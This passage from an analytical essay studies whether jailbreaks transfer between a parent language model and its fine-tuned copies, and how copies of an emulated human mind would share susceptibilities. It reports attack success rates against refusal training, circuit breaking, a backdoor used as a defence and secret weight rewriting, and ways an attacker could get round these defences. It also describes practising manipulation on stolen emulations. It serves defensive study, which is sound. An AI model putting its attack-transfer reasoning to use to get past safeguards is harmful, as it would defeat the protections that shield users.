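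Fine-tuning on unusually uniform data can weaken even thorough safety training. The same researchers fine-tuned Meta's own Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmless examples that closely resembled one another. The share of its answers that were harmful rose from 0% to 56.3% with one source of examples and to 68.7% with another, compared with 75.0% after training on 100 explicitly harmful examples. The researchers think the model fits too narrowly to such data and loses its earlier training. Specialized data don't always have this effect. The small, specialized legal and cybersecurity datasets that Pandey and colleagues used left refusals of plain requests almost unchanged.

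### Training that aims to protect

A developer can add safety training to whatever else a copy learns. Tan and colleagues tested three kinds against PGP, their attack tuned for transfer. The first adds 1,000 harmful requests, each with a refusal, to the fine-tuning data. The second adds 1,000 examples that teach the model to identify the intention behind a request. The third, called circuit breaking, adds a LoRA adapter that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful answers. They also tested their own defence, which secretly rewrites the parent's weights. The table shows PGP's transfer success rate in per cent.

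| Defence | Llama 2 7B descendants | Average of eight families | Lowest and highest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 75.9 | 62.6 to 89.0 |
| Refusal examples | 66.6 | 64.9 | 51.6 to 75.4 |
| Intention examples | 58.8 | 59.7 | 47.4 to 72.4 |
| Circuit breaking | 54.6 | 58.6 | 48.0 to 66.8 |
| Secret rewriting | 18.2 | 26.1 | 16.4 to 33.8 |

On Llama 2 7B's descendants, refusal examples helped about as little as the safety reminder placed in the context. They did better in some other families, lowering the attack success rate by 20 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Circuit breaking was the best of the three training methods on average, but PGP still succeeded on more than half of requests.

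Refusal examples protect a model much better when the test is a plain request. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* mixed refusal examples (3% of the total) into the later training of the 7B model with dissimilar refusals. Harmful answers fell from 35.7% to 2.0% after training on chat summaries, and from 39.7% to 17.3% after training on general instructions. This is compatible with the result for PGP prompts. Refusal examples train a model again to refuse requests that it has started to answer, and the requests in those examples are plain. A PGP prompt disguises the request so that the model doesn't refuse, and 1,000 more refusals of undisguised requests do little to help the model refuse disguised ones.

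The same study also tested a defence that is itself a backdoor. The developer trains the copy to refuse harmful requests whenever a secret phrase is present, then adds the phrase to every conversation, hidden from the user. This cut harmful answers after general instructions from 39.7% to 5.7%. Like any backdoor, it would probably weaken with further training, so the developer might have to plant it again.

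Safety training should lower total vulnerability as well as transfer, because it targets the weakness itself. The transfer rates can't confirm this, since the attacker developed the prompts without access to the protected copies. The training data for all three defences are available or easy to imitate, so an attacker who expects one of them could practise on copies that have it. PGP might then succeed against the protected copies more often than the table shows.

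### Why would rewriting the weights protect anything?

The secret rewriting is the most effective defence in the table and the hardest to explain, because it changes none of the parent's answers.

Tan and colleagues argue that the rewriting gives the copy a different internal basis from its public parent, so an attack that relies on the public model's internal patterns no longer matches the copy.

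The explanation fails as stated, because the rewriting doesn't change the activity that PGP uses to steer its prompts. The reordering cancels out within each layer, and so does the rescaling of the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate the words of a prompt to one another. Each layer therefore passes on exactly the same activity as in the original. Before fine-tuning, the attack fits the rewritten parent as well as the original parent.

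The protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, probably from the rescaling. To see how, take two weights, $u$ and $v$, that affect the model's answers only through their product $y = uv$. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the other, so for a small step of size $\eta$ the product changes by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx -\eta\, g\,(u^2 + v^2)$$

where $g$ is how fast the training loss rises with $y$. The pairs 6 × 2 and 3 × 4 have the same product, but $u^2 + v^2$ is 40 for the first pair and 25 for the second, so the same training example changes the first model's behaviour 1.6 times as much. (The exact ratio depends on the training method.)

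A change in the overall speed of learning can't fully explain the protection, because Tan and colleagues found that PGP transferred about equally well across a range of learning rates. But the scaling randomly makes some parts of the network learn faster and others slower, so the copy may learn the same task by changing different parts of itself. In that case, the protected copy has moved in a different direction from an ordinary descendant, without ending up much farther from the parent.

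Another possibility is that the scaling itself changes the model's answers. Llama models keep track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers inside the attention mechanism, so the scaling cancels out exactly only if both numbers in a pair get the same factor. The formula that Tan and colleagues give allows a different factor for each number. Applied literally, it would change the answers before any fine-tuning, which might be enough to break a carefully tuned attack prompt. This would also help explain why the protected copies resisted PGP better than many unrelated models did, which lost ancestry can't explain.

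The protected copies' performance on ordinary tasks suggests that any such damage was small. Their errors on held-out text were almost the same as those of ordinary descendants, and they scored about the same on mathematics. On one coding task, 80.0% of their programs were valid Python, compared with 83.1% for an ordinary descendant, and on another, 96.1% had valid structure, compared with 100%. Sending the PGP prompts to the rewritten parent before fine-tuning would show whether the rewriting itself had changed Llama 2 7B. If it hadn't, the prompts should succeed 87% of the time, as they did on the original, and a much lower rate would mean that it had.

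### What the secret protects against

Tan and colleagues admit that an attacker with the protected copy's weights could, in principle, undo the defence by searching for a rearrangement close to the secret one, as earlier work on the same technique demonstrated. They answer that their attacker never has those weights. An attacker who did have them would not need to recover the secret anyway, because the rewriting is not designed to stop a direct attack.

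Another experiment tested an attacker who guesses the rearrangement. The attacker applies a random one to the public parent, fine-tunes a practice copy from it and uses that copy to develop prompts. After ten guesses for each of three model families, the best guess for each task averaged 29.9%, which is 4 to 5 points above the rates without guessing. Each guess took about 12 hours of processor time. Picking the best of ten noisy results would produce a gain of about that size by luck, so guessing probably didn't help.

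An attacker who can send messages to the copy is a more realistic threat to a public chatbot. Trial messages made PGP more successful against ordinary descendants, but Tan and colleagues tested the rewriting only against attackers who can't send any. An attacker who sees the copy's answers can notice which prompts are starting to work without knowing its weights. The 18.2% is therefore evidence of low transfer, but the copy's total vulnerability could be anywhere above that.

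If an organization uses the secret to rewrite the parent once and makes all its copies from the result, the copies share a parent again, and anyone who obtains that parent can attack them all as before. Giving each copy its own rearrangement avoids this. The guessing experiment suggests that it would work between siblings too, since prompts developed with differently rearranged practice copies transferred poorly. But the organization could no longer combine what its copies learn by averaging their weights. The technique comes from earlier research that aimed to prevent this kind of merging.

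Even then, the rearrangement protects only copies that are later fine-tuned. If a rewritten copy only accumulates memories and its weights don't change again, it gives the same answers as its parent in any given context, so every attack that works on the parent in that context also works on the copy.

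## Would copies of a human-like mind behave like fine-tuned models?

Copies of an emulated person would probably share general susceptibilities for years but more quickly lose weaknesses that depend on a particular belief or memory. Nobody can test this, because no one has emulated a human brain. The closest evidence comes from studies that tested the same people repeatedly over decades, and from identical twins.

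### What writers on emulation have claimed

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. An employer could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Every copy would begin with the saved emulation's motives and loyalties, so researchers could test some copies exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of their software, and trust the rest. Shulman expects that copies might change their values as their experiences differ, so he proposes replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short time. He imagines governments staffing armies and police forces with billions of copies in this way.

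He doesn't discuss attacks that work on many copies, but his argument applies to them too. Anyone who stole the saved state could run staged situations of their own until they found a lie or a threat that worked, and it would probably work on every fresh copy. Replacing the copies after each task removes whatever protection divergence would have given. But it also erases an attacker's progress, so a manipulation that needs weeks of friendship would have to fit into a single task.

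Shulman's plan for enforcing treaties would hold up better. Each monitoring team would include copies from every party's lineage, and each member could alert the outside world independently. He proposed mixing lineages because the parties wouldn't trust each other, but it would also leave the other lineages able to raise the alarm if an attack were tuned to one.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of emulations, or ems. A new em has exactly the same memories and mental habits as its original, and their experiences diverge from then on. Most ems fear mind theft, and the chapter summaries give torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments as the reasons. The summaries don't list practising on a stolen mind to manipulate other copies of the same person, although this would be profitable in Hanson's economy. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive *clans*, each made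 up of all the copies of one person, so a thief with one mind from each would be prepared for most of the workforce. Copies that last no longer than a working day also do most of the work, so they have little time to diverge.

In Hanson's account, clans can coach their members using statistics from the lives of similar copies, but he expects teams to develop distinctive cultures that make this coaching less useful. Those cultures might also make an attack developed on one copy less useful against another. He leaves open whether a shared identity fades gradually or abruptly as copies diverge.

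In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilize world politics. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing the technology openly, which seems safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations but may be more dangerous if they can't.

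These conclusions are about computers. A secure computer doesn't protect the mind running on it from a lie in an ordinary message, though it does keep the liar from getting a copy to practise on. Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer because it would increase the initial population of emulations. For shared weaknesses, the number of different people scanned would matter more than the total number of emulations.

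*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a thought experiment about genetic clones, gives an example of how defenders benefit from knowing about a weakness they share. A clan prone to coeliac disease would know about it from each member's birth, and its cooks wouldn't use recipes with gluten. But an attacker, unlike gluten, would adapt to such precautions.

### How a life differs from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a small model can take less than an hour, while a person is awake for nearly 6,000 hours a year, and much of their experience in that time is new. This should make transfer lower than in the model experiments, especially if new material reduces weaknesses faster than repeated material, as it seemed to in Zhan and colleagues' software agent.

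Two things weaken this effect. As with fine-tuning, most experience may barely change any particular weakness, and minds may learn less as they age. Hanson expects ems to become inflexible with experience, until they can no longer compete with younger ones and retire after at most a few centuries of subjective time. He also expects most working ems to be 50 or older, so an attack that works on one of them might keep working on its copies for longer than it would on copies of a 20-year-old.

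It probably matters more whether experience changes deep dispositions or only adds memories. Suppose someone copies a bookkeeper who can't refuse anybody who sounds upset. One copy spends five years auditing shipping companies, and the other spends them running a choir. A tearful caller might still talk either of them into making a payment. If most experience is like this, the two bookkeepers resemble language models with the same weights and different memories, and ordinary memories didn't reliably protect those models. That would increase transfer. But if running a choir involves rejecting many upset singers, the second bookkeeper may learn to refuse the caller too.

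A mind that learns continuously can also learn from an attack, unlike a language model with fixed weights and no stored memories, which will fall for the same trick repeatedly. A bookkeeper who has lost money to a tearful caller, for example, will hesitate next time. This reduces transfer, but only to copies that have already been attacked and noticed it. An attacker can avoid the effect by trying each trick only once on each copy.

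The protection therefore depends on copies warning one another. Suppose a trick works on 80% of copies that haven't heard of it and 20% of those that have. An attacker who tries it on 1,000 copies at once succeeds with about 800. If the attacker tries it on one copy first, and that copy warns the others before the attacker tries them, the attacker succeeds with about 200.

Stolen copies would help someone attacking an emulation even more than they help someone attacking a language model. A con artist who fails with a living person makes that person suspicious, but with a saved emulation can start again from the same moment as often as necessary. The attacker could also let several stolen copies live different lives and keep only the tricks that worked on all of them, much as Tan and colleagues' strongest attack used practice models. Hanson's typical emulation runs 1,000 times faster than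 a human, so a copy could live a year in about nine hours.

### Suggestibility over 25 years

Psychologists have measured one kind of susceptibility, *hypnotizability*, in the same people over decades. It is a person's tendency to respond to suggestions during hypnosis, such as a suggestion that an arm is moving by itself. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989), in *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period*, followed 50 people who had taken a 12-item test as students between 1958 and 1962. They took it again in 1970 and 1985.

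In *The influence of experience and modality of presentation*, Rasch and Cordi (2024) tested 102 students twice, one to six weeks apart, on a different, self-scored scale. *How is hypnosis measured?*, an introduction to the research, reports twin results from a 1973 study by Morgan. The table shows the correlations between scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
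| Same person, 10 years apart | 0.64 |
| Same person, 15 years apart | 0.82 |
| Same person, 25 years apart | 0.71 |
| Same person, 1 to 6 weeks apart (self-scored test) | 0.44 |
| Identical twins | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| Fraternal twins | 0.08 to 0.18 |

Over 25 years, the average score didn't change significantly, and the median person's score changed by one point. The correlations didn't fall steadily with time. If people drifted a little further from where they started each year, with nothing pulling them back, the 25-year correlation should be about 0.64 × 0.82, or 0.52. The measured 0.71 fits better with a lasting disposition plus some variation from one test to the next, although with a sample of 50, chance could explain part of the gap.

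This gives a rough estimate for two copies of a student, both tested 25 years after the copying. If each copy's score had drifted independently from the original, the two scores would correlate at about 0.50 (0.71 × 0.71). If the student had a fixed disposition and only the test results varied, the correlation would be 0.71.

The low correlation over a few weeks shows how much these figures depend on the test itself. Repeated scores on a noisy test correlate weakly even if the trait never changes, so all these figures probably understate how stable the disposition is. Rasch and Cordi also tested a separate group of 77 students before and after two weeks in which some listened daily to a hypnosis recording meant to improve sleep, some did relaxation exercises and some did neither. Average scores fell from 6.10 to 5.08 out of 12, and the kind of practice made no difference.

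Nearly all of that fall came from the highest-scoring students, whose average dropped from 8.09 to 5.97, while low scorers barely changed. But people who score high on a noisy test tend to score closer to average the next time anyway. If everyone's score fell by about one point and the retest correlation was 0.44, as it was in the other group, the high scorers should have averaged 5.96 and the low scorers 4.42. They averaged 5.97 and 4.41, so experience probably didn't protect the most suggestible students more than the others.

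The one-point fall may reflect attitude more than a change in the trait. *Is hypnotic suggestibility a stable trait?* (2008) also found lower scores at a second session, and the participants had become disengaged from the procedure. But coaching can raise scores. Rasch and Cordi describe earlier studies in which people became more responsive after being taught strategies for following suggestions. As with language models, the content of the experience seems to matter more than the amount.

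Hypnotizability is only loosely related to the weaknesses an attacker would exploit, though it does extend beyond hypnosis. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, the psychologist John Kihlstrom cites a 1961 study in which people's responses to suggestions with and without hypnosis correlated at 0.79. But someone who feels an arm grow heavy on request may still be very hard to swindle. As with the models, a person's score can also stay the same while the suggestions that work on them change.

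### Immune systems learn from attacks

The immune system is the best human example of susceptibility diverging despite a shared origin. It learns from attacks, so someone who has recovered from measles rarely catches it again. Brodin, Jojic and colleagues (2015), in *Variation in the human immune system is largely driven by non-heritable influences*, measured 204 features of the immune systems of 210 healthy twins aged 8 to 82, including counts of cell types and responses to chemical signals. For 77% of these features, influences other than inheritance explained more than half of the variation between people. For 58%, they explained more than 80%.

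*Aging and CMV discordance are associated with increased immune diversity* (Yan, Maecker and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 pairs of identical twins in this group aged 12 to 31 with nine pairs aged 42 to 59. Of 41 cell types, 17 were significantly correlated only in the younger twins, 11 in both age groups and three only in the older twins. Some of the 17 may not have diverged, because a correlation has to be higher to reach significance with nine pairs than with 14. For example, one of them had a correlation of 0.71 in the younger twins and 0.64 in the older twins.

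Their other measure, which doesn't have that problem, combined all the cell types into a single distance between two people. This distance grew with age by 0.33 a year for identical twins and 0.61 a year for unrelated people of similar age, so twins grew apart about half as fast. One influence was cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common virus that stays in the body for life. Twins were less alike in several cell types when only one of them had caught it.

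Catching CMV may also change how well a person resists other infections. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which high doses of the virus weakened mice's resistance to other viruses, and a human study in which carriers had better protection 18 months after a flu vaccine. An emulation that had survived one kind of manipulation might likewise become warier in general, or so preoccupied with that kind that it missed other kinds.

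But differences in blood measurements don't necessarily mean differences in susceptibility. In *No luck replicating the immune response in twins*, Baxter and Hodgkin (2015) point out that type 1 diabetes, lupus and one kind of thyroid disease are each around 80% heritable. Brodin and colleagues excluded people with many such diseases. They also compared twins using a single sample from each person, and many of the measurements vary a lot within one person. When they repeated 182 of the measurements on individual donors, only 26 had 95% of their repeats within a third of the average. So some of the difference between twins is ordinary fluctuation, and some comes from the random way the body assembles its immune receptors.

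Twins' responses to vaccines give a more direct comparison. Baxter and Hodgkin report that twins respond very similarly to many childhood vaccines, but Brodin and colleagues found no evidence of heritability in the responses of mostly adult twins to seasonal flu vaccine. One plausible reason is that adult twins have each been exposed to a different mix of flu strains, while a young child's immune system is being exposed to the vaccine for the first time. If minds work the same way, two copies would respond most alike to tricks that neither has encountered and differ most on familiar kinds of trick.

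### Why twins are only a weak lower guide

Identical twins begin with the same genes but form separate memories from the start. Two copies of a 40-year-old would share 40 years of memories, habits and fears when copied. Other things being equal, they should remain at least as similar as twins of the same age, so the similarity between twins gives a lower-bound estimate for copies. For hypnotizability, the correlation between twins is about 0.5 to 0.6.

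The estimate may be much too low, especially where experience matters most. The non-heritable influences that make twins differ include everything that has happened to them, such as catching CMV at 15. If someone copied a 40-year-old's body as well as the brain, both copies would have the same record of infections, and only later infections could make them differ. We therefore can't infer much about how quickly copies would diverge from the finding that experience explains most of the variation in an immune measurement.

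Twins are also a poor guide to whether specific attacks transfer. They are more like two models trained separately on the same text than two descendants of one finished model. In Chang and colleagues' study, sibling models shared their best jailbreak template far more often than separately pretrained models did. Twin studies that measure general suggestibility would miss most of that difference. A better test would check whether twins fall for the same suggestions, not just the same number.

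The lower estimate can also be wrong if copies go through things that no twins have. Hanson's ems might work for a century or more, and Shulman imagines experimenters altering emulations' software to mimic drugs or neurosurgery. Two copies altered in different ways could end up less alike than identical twins, and an attack that once worked on both might then work on only one.
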